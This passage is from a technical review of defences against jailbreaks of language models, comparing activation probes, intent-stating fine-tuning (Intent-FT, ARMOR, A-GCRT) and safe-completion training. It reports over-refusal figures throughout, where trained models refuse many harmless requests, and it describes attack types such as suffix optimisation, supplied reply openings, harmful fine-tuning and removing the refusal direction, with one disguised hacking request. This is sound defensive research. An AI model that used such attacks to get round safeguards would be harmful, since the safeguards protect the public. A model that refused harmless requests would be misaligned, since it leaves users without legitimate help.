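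Combining the probe with that classifier was more robust than using the classifier alone and took about a hundredth of the computation. The test covered conversations related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A saving of this size is possible when the probe checks every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones, for example one in a hundred, to the text classifier.

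The combination can also be more accurate because the errors of a probe and a text classifier are less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Suppose the probe flags 1% of harmless conversations and the text classifier flags 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of harmless conversations trigger both, compared with 1% if the classifier repeats all the probe's mistakes. With fewer shared false alarms, the operator can lower the thresholds and catch more harmful conversations.

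If a text classifier checks only the conversations that a probe flags, it never sees the harmful ones that the probe misses, so the operator should set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms. On Mishra and colleagues' reworded prompts, a linear probe with a low threshold caught most of the persuasive requests that models had answered, but it also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. A service could not refuse that many harmless requests, but it might be able to check them a second time, particularly if unusual wording is rare in its traffic.

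## Training a model to state the user's intent

A second check on a flagged request helps only if it can identify what the user wants despite the unusual wording. The chat model may be able to do this itself, since it has to interpret a request to answer it. In intent-based training, developers fine-tune the model to write down what the user is trying to achieve and to base its answer on that statement. The method grew out of a prompting technique that requires no training.

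### Asking for the intent in a prompt

The technique comes from Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*. They prompted the model twice for each request. They first asked it to state the request's essential intention, with attention to safety, ethics and law, without answering yet. They then asked it to answer with that intention in mind and to keep to its safety restrictions.

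They tested eight chat models from 2023 and 2024 against up to five kinds of jailbreak. Average attack success fell from 79.0% to 2.9% in Vicuna 7B and from 13.8% to 0.1% in Llama 3 8B. The extra step raised Vicuna's average time per request from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. These success rates may be too low, because for most attacks a reply counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "illegal" and "unethical". A model that has just considered ethics and law might use those words even in a harmful reply.

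The technique can fail in two ways, because the model may misread the request or may read it correctly and comply anyway. If $p$ is the probability that it states the intent correctly, and $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of a harmful reply after a correct and an incorrect intent, then

$$\Pr(\text{harmful reply}) = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

For example, if $p = 0.9$, $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.6$, the model gives a harmful reply 7.8% of the time. If $a$ is 0.2 instead, the rate rises to 24%, and even perfect recognition would only reduce it to 20%.

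Zhang and colleagues found large differences between models in how they acted on the intent. Vicuna 7B and MPT 30B both stated an intention for nearly every request in one set of jailbreaks, yet Vicuna gave harmful replies to 0.3% of them and MPT to 19.3%. (The researchers counted the intention as recognised whenever the reply opened with the required phrase, after finding that models which began this way went on to identify it.)

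Zhang and colleagues also replaced the stated intentions with a mask or with random tokens. The attack success rate rose as more of the intentions were replaced, but it stayed below 10% even when all of them were. Much of the protection therefore came from something other than the content of the intention. They attribute this to the format of the exchange, though the safety reminder in the second prompt could also explain it.

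### How Intent-FT works

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, August 2025) proposes Intent-FT, a method for training a model to state the user's intent. Ordinary safety training often teaches a model to refuse by opening with one of a few stock phrases, so an attack that keeps the model from using those phrases can remove the refusal. Intent-FT is meant to make the model begin with an interpretation of the request instead.

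The training data starts with 100 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, each paired with a plain version of the same request. A larger "teacher" model sees both versions and writes a short piece of reasoning that works out the plain request from the disguised one. The teacher then continues with a safe reply. The model in training sees only the disguised request, and has to produce both the reasoning, enclosed in a pair of tags, and the safe reply. (The paper names DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher in its main text and GPT-4.1 in an appendix.)

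About five times as many harmless examples have the same format. These contain no hidden request, so the teacher briefly restates what the user wants and then answers. Without these examples, the model could learn that stating an intent always leads to a refusal. When stating the intent, the teacher doesn't label the request as harmful or harmless, because a wrong label could lead the model to refuse a harmless request.

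Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Let $q$ be the request, $c$ the system prompt, $z$ the stated intent and $y$ the reply. The loss for one example is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(z \mid c, q) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y \mid c, q, z).$$

The first term trains the model to infer the intent, and the second trains it to base its answer on that intent. These terms correspond to the two ways Intention Analysis can fail. In use, software adds the opening tag to the end of every request, so the model writes an intent before it answers.

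### A harmless request with an alarming word

Yeo and colleagues illustrate the effect on over-refusal with the question "How can I smash my exam next week". The word "smash" often appears in violent requests, so a safeguard that heavily weights violent verbs may treat the question as harmful even after the model has processed all of it.

The Intent-FT model first states the user's intent, interpreting "smash" as doing well. Every token of the answer can attend to this statement as well as to the original question, so the model treats the question as a request for help with an exam. Models with other defences either refused the question or took it to be about cheating.

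Stating the user's intent can also cause over-refusal when the model gets the intent wrong. For example, if the model writes that an honest user wants to cheat, its answer will rely on that mistake. Intent-FT prevents over-refusal only when the model infers the intent correctly and then uses it in its answer.

### Results under attack

Yeo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Qwen2.5 7B (2024) and GPT-4.1 mini (2025). They used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. All three models refused every instruction when it was given in plain form. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and only a score of 10 counted as a successful attack. The attack that repeatedly rewrites a request counted as successful on an instruction if any of up to 45 attempts scored 10.

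The table gives attack success rates. A "supplied opening" means the prompt already contains the start of a compliant reply. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

| Model | Type of attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repeated rewriting | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Optimised suffix | 90% | 17% | 7% |
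| Llama 3.1 8B | Fictional scenario | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supplied opening | 41% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful fine-tuning | 71% | 62% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Repeated rewriting | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Optimised suffix | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fictional scenario | 63% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supplied opening | 56% | 36% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful fine-tuning | 70% | 54% | 0% |
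| GPT-4.1 mini | Repeated rewriting | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Optimised suffix | 63% | 48% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fictional scenario | 86% | 0% | 0% |

Intent-FT reduced the attack success rate in every row, and the highest remaining rate was 49%, on Qwen2.5 7B. Intention Analysis did about as well against the fictional scenario but much worse against most other attacks, especially on Qwen. This suggests that training made the protection depend less on how well the original model could interpret a disguised request.

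Ordinary safety fine-tuning, which pairs plain harmful requests with safe replies, left attack success on Llama at 98% under repeated rewriting and 92% under the optimised suffix, so more safety examples alone do not explain the improvement. However, those examples contained neither disguised requests nor stated intents, so the comparison does not show which of the two made the difference.

Because only a score of 10 counts as success, the rates leave out replies that were partly harmful. The mean scores give an idea of how many there were. If $h$ is the mean score over all requests and $u$ the attack success rate, the mean score of the other replies is

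$$r = \frac{h - 10u}{1-u}.$$

For Qwen under the optimised suffix, $h = 7.5$ and $u = 0.49$, so replies counted as failed attacks still averaged about 5.1. For Llama under repeated rewriting, such replies averaged 2.3 with Intent-FT and 5.6 with Intention Analysis. By this measure, Intent-FT's advantage over Intention Analysis against repeated rewriting is larger than the attack success rates of 19% and 32% suggest.

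Yeo and colleagues had to adapt the suffix attack to models that begin by stating the user's intent, and the adapted attack may have been weaker than the original. The results for harmful fine-tuning also depend on ten safe examples that the researchers mixed into the attacker's data for every defence. For Intent-FT, those examples included stated intents. An attacker with full control over the training data would have no reason to add these examples.

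### Over-refusal, general ability and the amount of data

On 250 harmless instructions from XSTest, Intent-FT was the only defence that lowered the refusal rate below the original model's in both Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. Ordinary safety fine-tuning and Intention Analysis raised refusals. These rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which may miss some refusals.

They attribute the improvement partly to not telling the model to follow safety standards. That explanation is doubtful, because their published system prompt does ask for a harmless response that follows safety guidelines. The harmless training examples, which repeatedly show the model stating an intent and then helping, are a more likely cause.

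Effects on general ability were small except on one benchmark for Llama. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on science questions (ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.8 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

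The model also has to write an intent before every answer, which takes time and computation even though most requests are harmless. Yeo and colleagues suggest using a classifier to decide when the model should state an intent. An activation probe could do this with little computation, but if it missed a disguised request, the model would respond without this protection.

To find out how much adversarial data the method needs, they trained versions of Llama on 0 to 100 disguised harmful requests, along with 500 harmless examples each time. Harmfulness fell steadily as they added disguised requests, and 60 were enough for strong protection. The version trained without any learned to state intents but remained highly vulnerable, so training a model to state intents does not protect it unless some of the training examples hide a harmful intent.

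Yeo and colleagues also tested the original models on rewritten requests that had already succeeded against them, this time adding the intents written by the trained models as context. The added intents stopped nearly all of these attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and many on Llama, but helped Qwen much less. The content of a good statement of intent evidently helps even a model without the training, provided that the model tends to refuse once it recognises harm.

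### What happens to the refusal direction

Intent-FT also changes the refusal direction, a difference in mean activations that strongly affects whether a model refuses. Yeo and colleagues extracted a new direction from each open model after training. Each new direction was shorter than the original model's, and removing it from the activations disabled refusal much less often.

To test whether the change came from the model's new weights or from the direction itself, the researchers swapped directions between the models. The direction from the Intent-FT model had little effect on the original model, while the original direction still produced a high attack success rate. The newly extracted direction is therefore less effective at disabling refusal, whatever else the training changed.

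Their explanation is that the trained model begins every reply in the same way. To test this, they converted activations at intermediate layers into next-token probabilities. In the original Llama, harmful requests led to tokens such as "cannot" and "I", and harmless ones to "Here". After Intent-FT, both kinds of request led to words such as "first", "the" and "to", which typically begin a statement of the user's intent.

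This can shorten the direction. Suppose, for example, that the activation at the end of the prompt has two components, one for the judgment of harm and one for the plan to refuse.

| Model | Harmful average | Harmless average | Difference of means | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 5) | (−2, −5) | (4, 10) | 10.8 |
| After Intent-FT | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 |

At this point the model is about to write an intent whether the request is harmful or harmless, so the difference of means no longer reflects a coming refusal or answer. It reflects only whether the model classifies the request as harmful. Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real activations, where harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups in Llama's middle layers. They conclude that the distinction survives but is spread over several directions.

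If this account is right, the training would affect harm probes differently depending on what they measure. Mishra and colleagues found that scores at the last template token mostly follow the model's plan to refuse. Such a score should become less useful when the plan forms only after the model states the intent, while a score based on the model's judgment of harm might remain useful. Yeo and colleagues did not test harm probes, so an operator who combines one with Intent-FT should refit it and measure its accuracy again.

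The weaker direction offers only limited protection against someone who can modify the model's activations. Removing the direction had little effect, but a stronger intervention, which subtracts a larger fixed amount, still made a substantial share of jailbreaks succeed. The stronger intervention also damaged the model's knowledge, lowering the trained Llama's accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the subject, on a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Yeo and colleagues call this benefit limited. They applied only the milder intervention to the original models, so some of the difference between the original and trained models may come from the strength of the intervention rather than from Intent-FT.

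### Related methods and later tests

*ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), published a month before Intent-FT, describes a similar method that trains a model on about 50,000 examples. The model first uses a list of known strategies in the system prompt to identify how a request may be disguised. It then states the core intent and checks it against a written safety policy. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average success rate of two optimised attacks fell from 97% to 6%. In an analysis of these attacks, the trained model responded safely every time it extracted the correct intent, and the policy check caught some of the harmful requests whose intent the model had misread.

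ARMOR increased over-refusal, lowering the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered from 96.8% to 86.0%. Intent-FT, by contrast, made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse fewer harmless requests. ARMOR's explicit policy check may explain the difference, but the two methods also differ in their training data and in the models tested.

Other defences extract the user's intent without training the chat model to state it. *SAID* (2025) has the model reduce a request to its core intents, tests each one separately, and rejects the request if the model refuses any of them. In experiments that included Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) found that a defence worked better when it selected the parts of a request that expressed the user's intent than when it selected random parts.

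Intent-based fine-tuning has performed less well in outside tests than in the original ones. *One Leak Away* (2025) and *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), both mainly about attacks, found that it only partly reduced attack success.

The most detailed recent evidence on whether a correct intent matters comes from safety classifiers rather than chat models. In June 2026, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected 1,275 difficult prompts and had people write down what each user wanted and whether the request was harmful. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to state an intent and give a verdict, using a form of reinforcement learning that generates several outputs for each prompt and favours those with higher rewards. The reward was a product:

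$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{label}} \times R_{\text{length}} \times R_{\text{intent}}.$$

If the verdict is wrong, $R_{\text{label}}$ is zero, so the model gets no reward even for a well-stated intent. Another language model judges how well the stated intent matches the human one, and $R_{\text{intent}}$ depends on that judgment. A comparison version of the classifier also had to state an intent, but its reward covered only the format and the verdict.

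Over five outside benchmarks, the comparison version had an average F1 score of 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.807 to 0.830) and the full version 0.836 (0.824 to 0.847). The intervals overlap slightly. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without additional training. Rewarding accurate intents therefore seems to help, but most of the classifier's performance did not depend on that reward. The judge also agreed with an expert about intents in only 74% of a sample, compared with 80% agreement between two people.

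A simpler classifier, trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same data, made both kinds of error that can occur with Intention Analysis. When it labelled harmful requests as safe, its stated intent often repeated the disguise. In some false alarms, it described a harmless goal correctly but still judged the request harmful because of an alarming word. Reinforcement learning corrected 71 false alarms in one benchmark of real conversations. In six of them, the two classifiers stated very similar intents but reached opposite verdicts.

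Ferrao and colleagues tested only the classification of single prompts, and they caution that the gains may not carry over to a complete assistant. An assistant also has to write the answer, and the user's purpose may change or become clear only gradually over many turns.

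## Testing whether intent-based training is less brittle

Intent-FT lowered attack success under every type of attack that Yeo and colleagues tried, while harm probes often failed on reworded requests. This suggests that training a model to state the user's intent might avoid the weaknesses of activation-level safeguards. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. Activation-level safeguards fail on new wording and formats because they respond to surface features.
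2. To write down the user's intent, a model has to work out what the request is really for.
3. The model's answer then follows from the intent it has written.

If all three are true, a model trained this way should treat a request the same regardless of its wording or format. Researchers have tested only parts of this argument.

### Surface features in the training data

Surface features explain many of the probes' failures, but Mishra and colleagues' linear probe, trained on 2,000 examples per class, lost no AUROC when persuasive framing replaced the plain wording of harmful requests. So a safeguard isn't brittle just because it reads activations. Much depends on the training data, and intent-based training also learns from examples.

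In the training data for Intent-FT, every harmful request is disguised and every harmless one appears in its original wording. The model could therefore have told the two classes apart just by noticing a role-play or an invented justification. It may have learned partly to state a harmful intent whenever a request has an elaborate framing. The over-refusal test used by Yeo and colleagues would not detect this, because it contains plain questions with alarming words rather than harmless requests inside a role-play.

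Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*. They put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven families of "wrapper", their term for forms such as role-play that can surround any request. They trained the model to write out the original request between two tags, then reply as it would have to that request alone. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, when they left out parts of this method. Refusal rates for harmful requests are averages over five sets of reworded requests from SORRY-Bench, and over-refusal is measured on difficult harmless requests from OR-Bench.

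| Harmless training examples | States the intent | Harmful requests refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | no | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Plain | no | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Wrapped | no | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| Plain | yes | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Wrapped | yes | 63.6% | 69.7% |

Compared with training on plain harmless examples and no stated intents, adding stated intents raised refusals of harmful requests by 6.7 percentage points, and wrapping the harmless examples raised them by 2.8 points. Doing both raised them by 22.8 points. Stating the intent therefore helped most when the model could no longer use the wrapper to identify harmful requests. Intent-FT resembles the fourth row, so wrapping its harmless examples might improve it. However, all four trained versions refused at least twice as many harmless requests as the original model, so some of their protection may come from a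 general tendency to refuse.

To reduce over-refusal, Wu and colleagues developed another version of the training, A-GCRT, which penalises the model for changing its decision between wrappers. At the first token after the stated intent, it computes a score $s$, the log-probability of the likeliest refusal word minus that of the likeliest answering word. For three wrapped versions of one request, with average score $\bar{s}$, the two penalties are

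$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(s_i - \bar{s})^2, \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = \begin{cases}\max(0,\, m - \bar{s}) & \text{if the request is harmful,}\\ \max(0,\, m + \bar{s}) & \text{if it is harmless,}\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is a margin, set to 5 in the main experiments. Suppose a harmful request scores 4, 1 and −2 in three wrappers, so that the model leans towards answering the last one. The average is 1, the first penalty is 6 and the second is 4. Training reduces them by bringing the scores together and moving them towards refusal.

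On Qwen, A-GCRT raised refusals of reworded harmful requests to 46.7%. Average attack success over 15 families of attack absent from training fell from 48.3% to 16.8%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench also fell, to 17.4%, so these results are the best evidence that intent-based training can carry over to new wordings.

Refusals of harmless requests also rose with intent-based training, from 10.7% to 16.3% on XSTest for Qwen, and on OR-Bench by 8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 points for Mistral 7B. Wu and colleagues did not test harmless requests in the 15 unfamiliar forms, so the models may have refused the attacks partly because the forms were unfamiliar.

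The results also depend on the order of the training stages. A model trained in two stages for maximum safety refused 63.7% of the reworded harmful requests. When Wu and colleagues reversed the order, the model refused 22.2%, about as many as before any training.

### Inferring a disguised intent

The activations a model uses to state a user's intent come from the user's words, including any disguise. A persuasive framing that lowers a probe's score could therefore also lead the model to state an innocent intent.

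Yeo and colleagues give an example of this, in which an attacker presented a request for hacking instructions as research for a novel. When Qwen2.5 7B was prompted to state the intention first, it described the purpose as storytelling and then gave the instructions. The Intent-FT version identified the novel as a disguise and offered general advice on writing about the subject. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often either result occurs.

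A written statement might recover a purpose that no linear probe can detect at the last instruction token. Such a probe uses activations from a single position, whereas a statement may run to dozens of tokens, and the model can use each one to interpret the request further.

Ferrao and colleagues measured how closely stated intents matched on difficult prompts, which they chose because an automatic classifier was unsure whether they were harmful. Using sentence embeddings, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between the intents that different people wrote for the same prompt, and 0.50 between people's intents and those written by an untrained Llama 3.1 8B. The measure is rough, since two statements about a novelist can be similar even if only one mentions the harmful instructions. Still, the results suggest that asking a model for the intent is often not enough on hard prompts.

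People also disagreed about which of these prompts were harmful. Cohen's kappa for their judgments was 0.55, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some requests may have no single correct intent for the model to learn.

Written reasoning may also help less against persuasion than against other rewordings. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla et al., 2026) compared safety fine-tuning with and without reasoning on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Adding reasoning lowered attack success from 31.9% to 11.3% for requests in unusual writing styles, but only from 9.7% to 7.6% for persuasive requests. The persuasive requests had less room for improvement, so these results don't establish that reasoning helps less against persuasion.

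### When the answer contradicts the stated intent

Identifying the intent correctly also does not guarantee a safe answer. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples, then prompted it to analyse the intent of a harmful request. Its output labelled the intent as harmful but still included a harmful answer.

To find out why, they compared the model's predictions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, token by token. The largest changes were in the first few tokens of the reply. The fine-tuning had changed how the model began its answers without removing its ability to recognise harm. The Intent-FT model's predictions changed less, and it refused the same request, although the safe examples mixed into the attacker's data may have helped.

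Hu and colleagues found similar mismatches in models they had trained to reason before answering. In about 15% of failures, either the reasoning was correct and the answer unsafe, or the reasoning was wrong and the answer safe. They therefore weighted the reasoning and the answer separately in preference training. For example, if the rejected reply's reasoning is 1 point more harmful than the preferred reply's and its answer is 4 points more harmful, the answer receives 80% of the weight.

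A more basic worry is that the model's answer may be fixed before it writes any reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The word at that position predicted this much less accurately.

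They then cut each piece of reasoning short and generated eight answers from the same beginning. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of answers that refuse. This is 1 when half the answers refuse and 0 when they all agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2, which is about the value when one answer in twenty differs from the rest.

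The reasoning sometimes appeared to weigh both sides, shifting from sentences that favoured refusal to sentences that favoured answering, or the reverse. Between 71% and 92% of these shifts had no statistically significant effect on the answer. The rest usually moved the answer in the same direction as the text, so written reasoning can influence a decision, though it rarely did here.

These models had not learned to state an intent in a fixed form, and Intent-FT may work differently. The best evidence that the stated intent affects the answer comes from Yeo and colleagues' experiment on models without Intent-FT training. Adding intents written by the trained models stopped many attacks that had succeeded before, and intents from one model also helped another. The added text could not have changed the answer if the request alone had already fixed the model's decision.

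That experiment had no control in which the added text was neutral or described the wrong intent. Such a control matters because Zhang and colleagues' prompting method kept much of its protection even without meaningful intentions. The extra step may also make a model more cautious in general. When Wu and colleagues tested the same method on Qwen2.5 7B, refusals of reworded harmful requests rose from 22.1% to 43.2%, but over-refusal on OR-Bench rose from 25.7% to 64.1%.

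### Dependence on the tag

Intent-FT depends on the prompt format because it uses an opening tag and a dedicated system prompt that tells the model to begin with the user's intentions and give a safe answer. If an application drops the tag or replaces the system prompt, the model may answer without stating an intent. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) notes that intent-based defences typically need special modules or extra steps while the model is in use.

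Yeo and colleagues also report that the system prompt can become a trigger, tying what the model learns to part of the format. Adding the prompt only to the harmful training examples gave better protection but severely damaged the model's general ability, so they added it to every example.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a run without the tag or with a different chat template. The closest evidence is the low success rate of attacks that supply the start of a compliant answer, which suggests that the protection can survive one serious disruption of the format. But Yeo and colleagues attribute this result to the tag, because the trained model starts writing an intent whenever the tag appears. The result therefore supports using the training and tag together, but cannot show what the training would achieve alone.

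The main results compare Intent-FT with safety prompts and other kinds of fine-tuning, but not with any activation-level safeguard. An appendix adds two text classifiers, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3. When either one protected Llama, attacks that repeatedly rewrote the request still succeeded more than half the time, compared with 19% for Intent-FT. Nobody has tested a harm probe or a rerouted model against the same attacks.

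Another appendix provides some evidence that the stated intents themselves matter. Yeo and colleagues used 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones to train a Llama model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The version trained to state intents was less vulnerable to repeated rewriting of requests than one trained without them, and it refused fewer harmless XSTest requests. Both versions still received the requests in the expected format.

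### How robust reasoning models are

Reasoning models allow a broader test because they all write out their reasoning before they answer. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that safeguards based on this reasoning can also be brittle, and described them as "necessary but not sufficient".

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families, using 56 types of jailbreak among other attacks. The three safest were reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. Even so, supplying the start of the response multiplied attack success by 3.4 on average across the models. Similar text raised attack success by only 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points at the end of the user's message, compared with 34.6 to 41.4 at the start of the response. The position of text relative to the template's markers can therefore matter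 more than the text itself.

The ranking does not show that reasoning made the safest models safe, because they also differ from the others in training data and developer. Gemma 3 27B, which does not reason before answering, was among the safest five. A low attack success rate can also come with over-refusal. In Ri and colleagues' tests on difficult prompts, GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest attack success rate of the four models, 26.5%, but refused 44.9% of harmless requests. Qwen3 8B complied with 86.9% of harmful requests and refused only 6.0% of harmless ones.

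Turning the reasoning on left the majority decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model had both lower attack success and lower over-refusal with the reasoning on.

Ri and colleagues also tested six methods of safety training. The closest to intent-based training was R1-ACT, which teaches a model to assess a request's harmfulness as part of its reasoning. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered attack success from 86.9% to 57.0% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 37.8%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it made both measures worse, and attack success rose from 26.5% to 54.6%. None of the six methods consistently improved both across the models. Evidently, training a model to write about safety before it answers is not enough to make its decisions more accurate.

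### Training on the safety of the answer

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's different approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argue that a user's intent is often hidden or unclear, and that many requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity are dual-use, meaning that the same information has both legitimate and harmful uses. A student and an attacker could send exactly the same words, and a model that sees only those words would have to output the same intent for both, so even perfect interpretation could not tell them apart.

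In one example, two requests asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to decide between answering and refusing, gave the details when the request sounded neutral and refused when it sounded more suspicious. The wording changed the intent that the model inferred, although the information would have been equally dangerous either way.

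Safe-completion training instead judges what the answer contains. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a restricted answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers an alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply by

$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, and so earn nothing. A bare refusal with $h = 0.2$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.2, while a safe general explanation with $h = 0.7$ earns 0.7. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives, so the model can earn a reward even when it cannot safely do what the user asked.

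Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which received safe-completion training but differed in many other ways too. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. A reasoning model classified every prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded the replies.

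In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activities. Safe replies to malicious prompts became more helpful by over 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, mostly because the model offered alternatives instead of only refusing. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

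GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe replies had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about 0.5 points, so the comparison of production models probably overstates the training method's effect.

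Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%. These results make it less likely that the automatic grader scored replies higher simply because they suited OpenAI's policy.

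These results support judging the answer when the intent is unclear, but they do not show that the method is less brittle than intent-based training. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the two, and they did not systematically reword the same requests or change the prompt template. Intent still matters in their policy, since the model should refuse even general information to a user who openly states a harmful purpose.

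A developer could combine the two approaches by training a model to state the intent and also rewarding it for leaving dangerous details out of the answer. This would give some protection when the stated intent is wrong.

### A test that combines templates and rewordings

A fair test would start from one open model and give every method the same training requests, with the same wrappers around harmful and harmless ones. It would compare five systems:

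- the original model
- the original model with a harm probe at the last instruction token
- a version with preference training
- a version with intent-based training
- a version fine-tuned on the same requests and answers as the intent-trained one, but without stated intents

The last version is needed to separate the effect of stating the intent from the effect of the additional examples.

The tester would run each system with four templates: the model's own, the same template with a new system prompt, a generic template, and the model's own template without the intent tag. The last change affects only the intent-trained version. Within each template, the tester would present the same requests in plain wording, with surface rewording, with persuasive framing, and inside a jailbreak-style wrapper. Training should leave out at least one family of each kind of rewording. The tester should reword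 the harmless requests in the same ways and add a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

Testing every combination matters because a safeguard may survive a new template and a new wording separately but fail when they occur together. If $D(t, w)$ is the share of harmful requests caught with template $t$ and wording $w$, and 0 marks the original version of each, the extra loss from the combination is

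$$E = D(t,0) + D(0,w) - D(0,0) - D(t,w).$$

Suppose a safeguard catches 90% under the original conditions, 85% with a new template and 70% with a new wording. If the losses simply added up, it would catch 65% with both changes. If it catches 40%, the extra loss is 25 percentage points.

The systems also have to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. The tester can adjust a probe's threshold, but a trained model only answers or refuses. To give the model an adjustable threshold too, the tester can sample 20 replies to each request, use the share of refusals as the score, and choose the cut-off that gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If a model refuses too many harmless requests to reach 5% at any cut-off, the tester should compare all the systems at a higher rate.

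Each system needs two cut-offs. One is fixed using plain requests in the original template, and the tester resets the other for each combination using separate requests. Comparing the results under the two cut-offs shows how much of the loss is a calibration failure. With 1,000 harmless requests per combination, a 5% false-alarm rate means 50 false alarms and has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 300 harmful requests, the margin for a detection rate near 50% is about 5.7 points.

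For the intent-trained version, the tester should score the stated intent and the final answer separately.

| Stated intent | Final answer | Meaning for a harmful request | Meaning for a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Appropriate | The method worked | The method worked |
| Correct | Inappropriate | The model recognised the harm and complied | The model understood the request and refused |
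| Incorrect | Appropriate | Something other than the stated intent prevented harm | The mistake did not affect the answer |
| Incorrect | Inappropriate | The disguise may have misled the model | The model inferred a harmful purpose |

The people or models that judge the intent should not see the answer, because a refusal could make a vague statement of intent look more accurate. Human checks are also necessary, since the judgments of Ferrao and colleagues' automatic intent judge often differed from an expert's.

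Finally, the tester should replace the model's stated intent with, in turn, a correct intent written by a person, a neutral sentence and an incorrect intent, and regenerate the answer each time. If all three lead to the same answer, the model is not using the content of the statement, and any advantage over preference training must have another cause. If the correct intent improves the answers and the incorrect one makes them worse, the content influences the model's answers. Repeating the replacements in each template would show whether that influence persists when the format changes.
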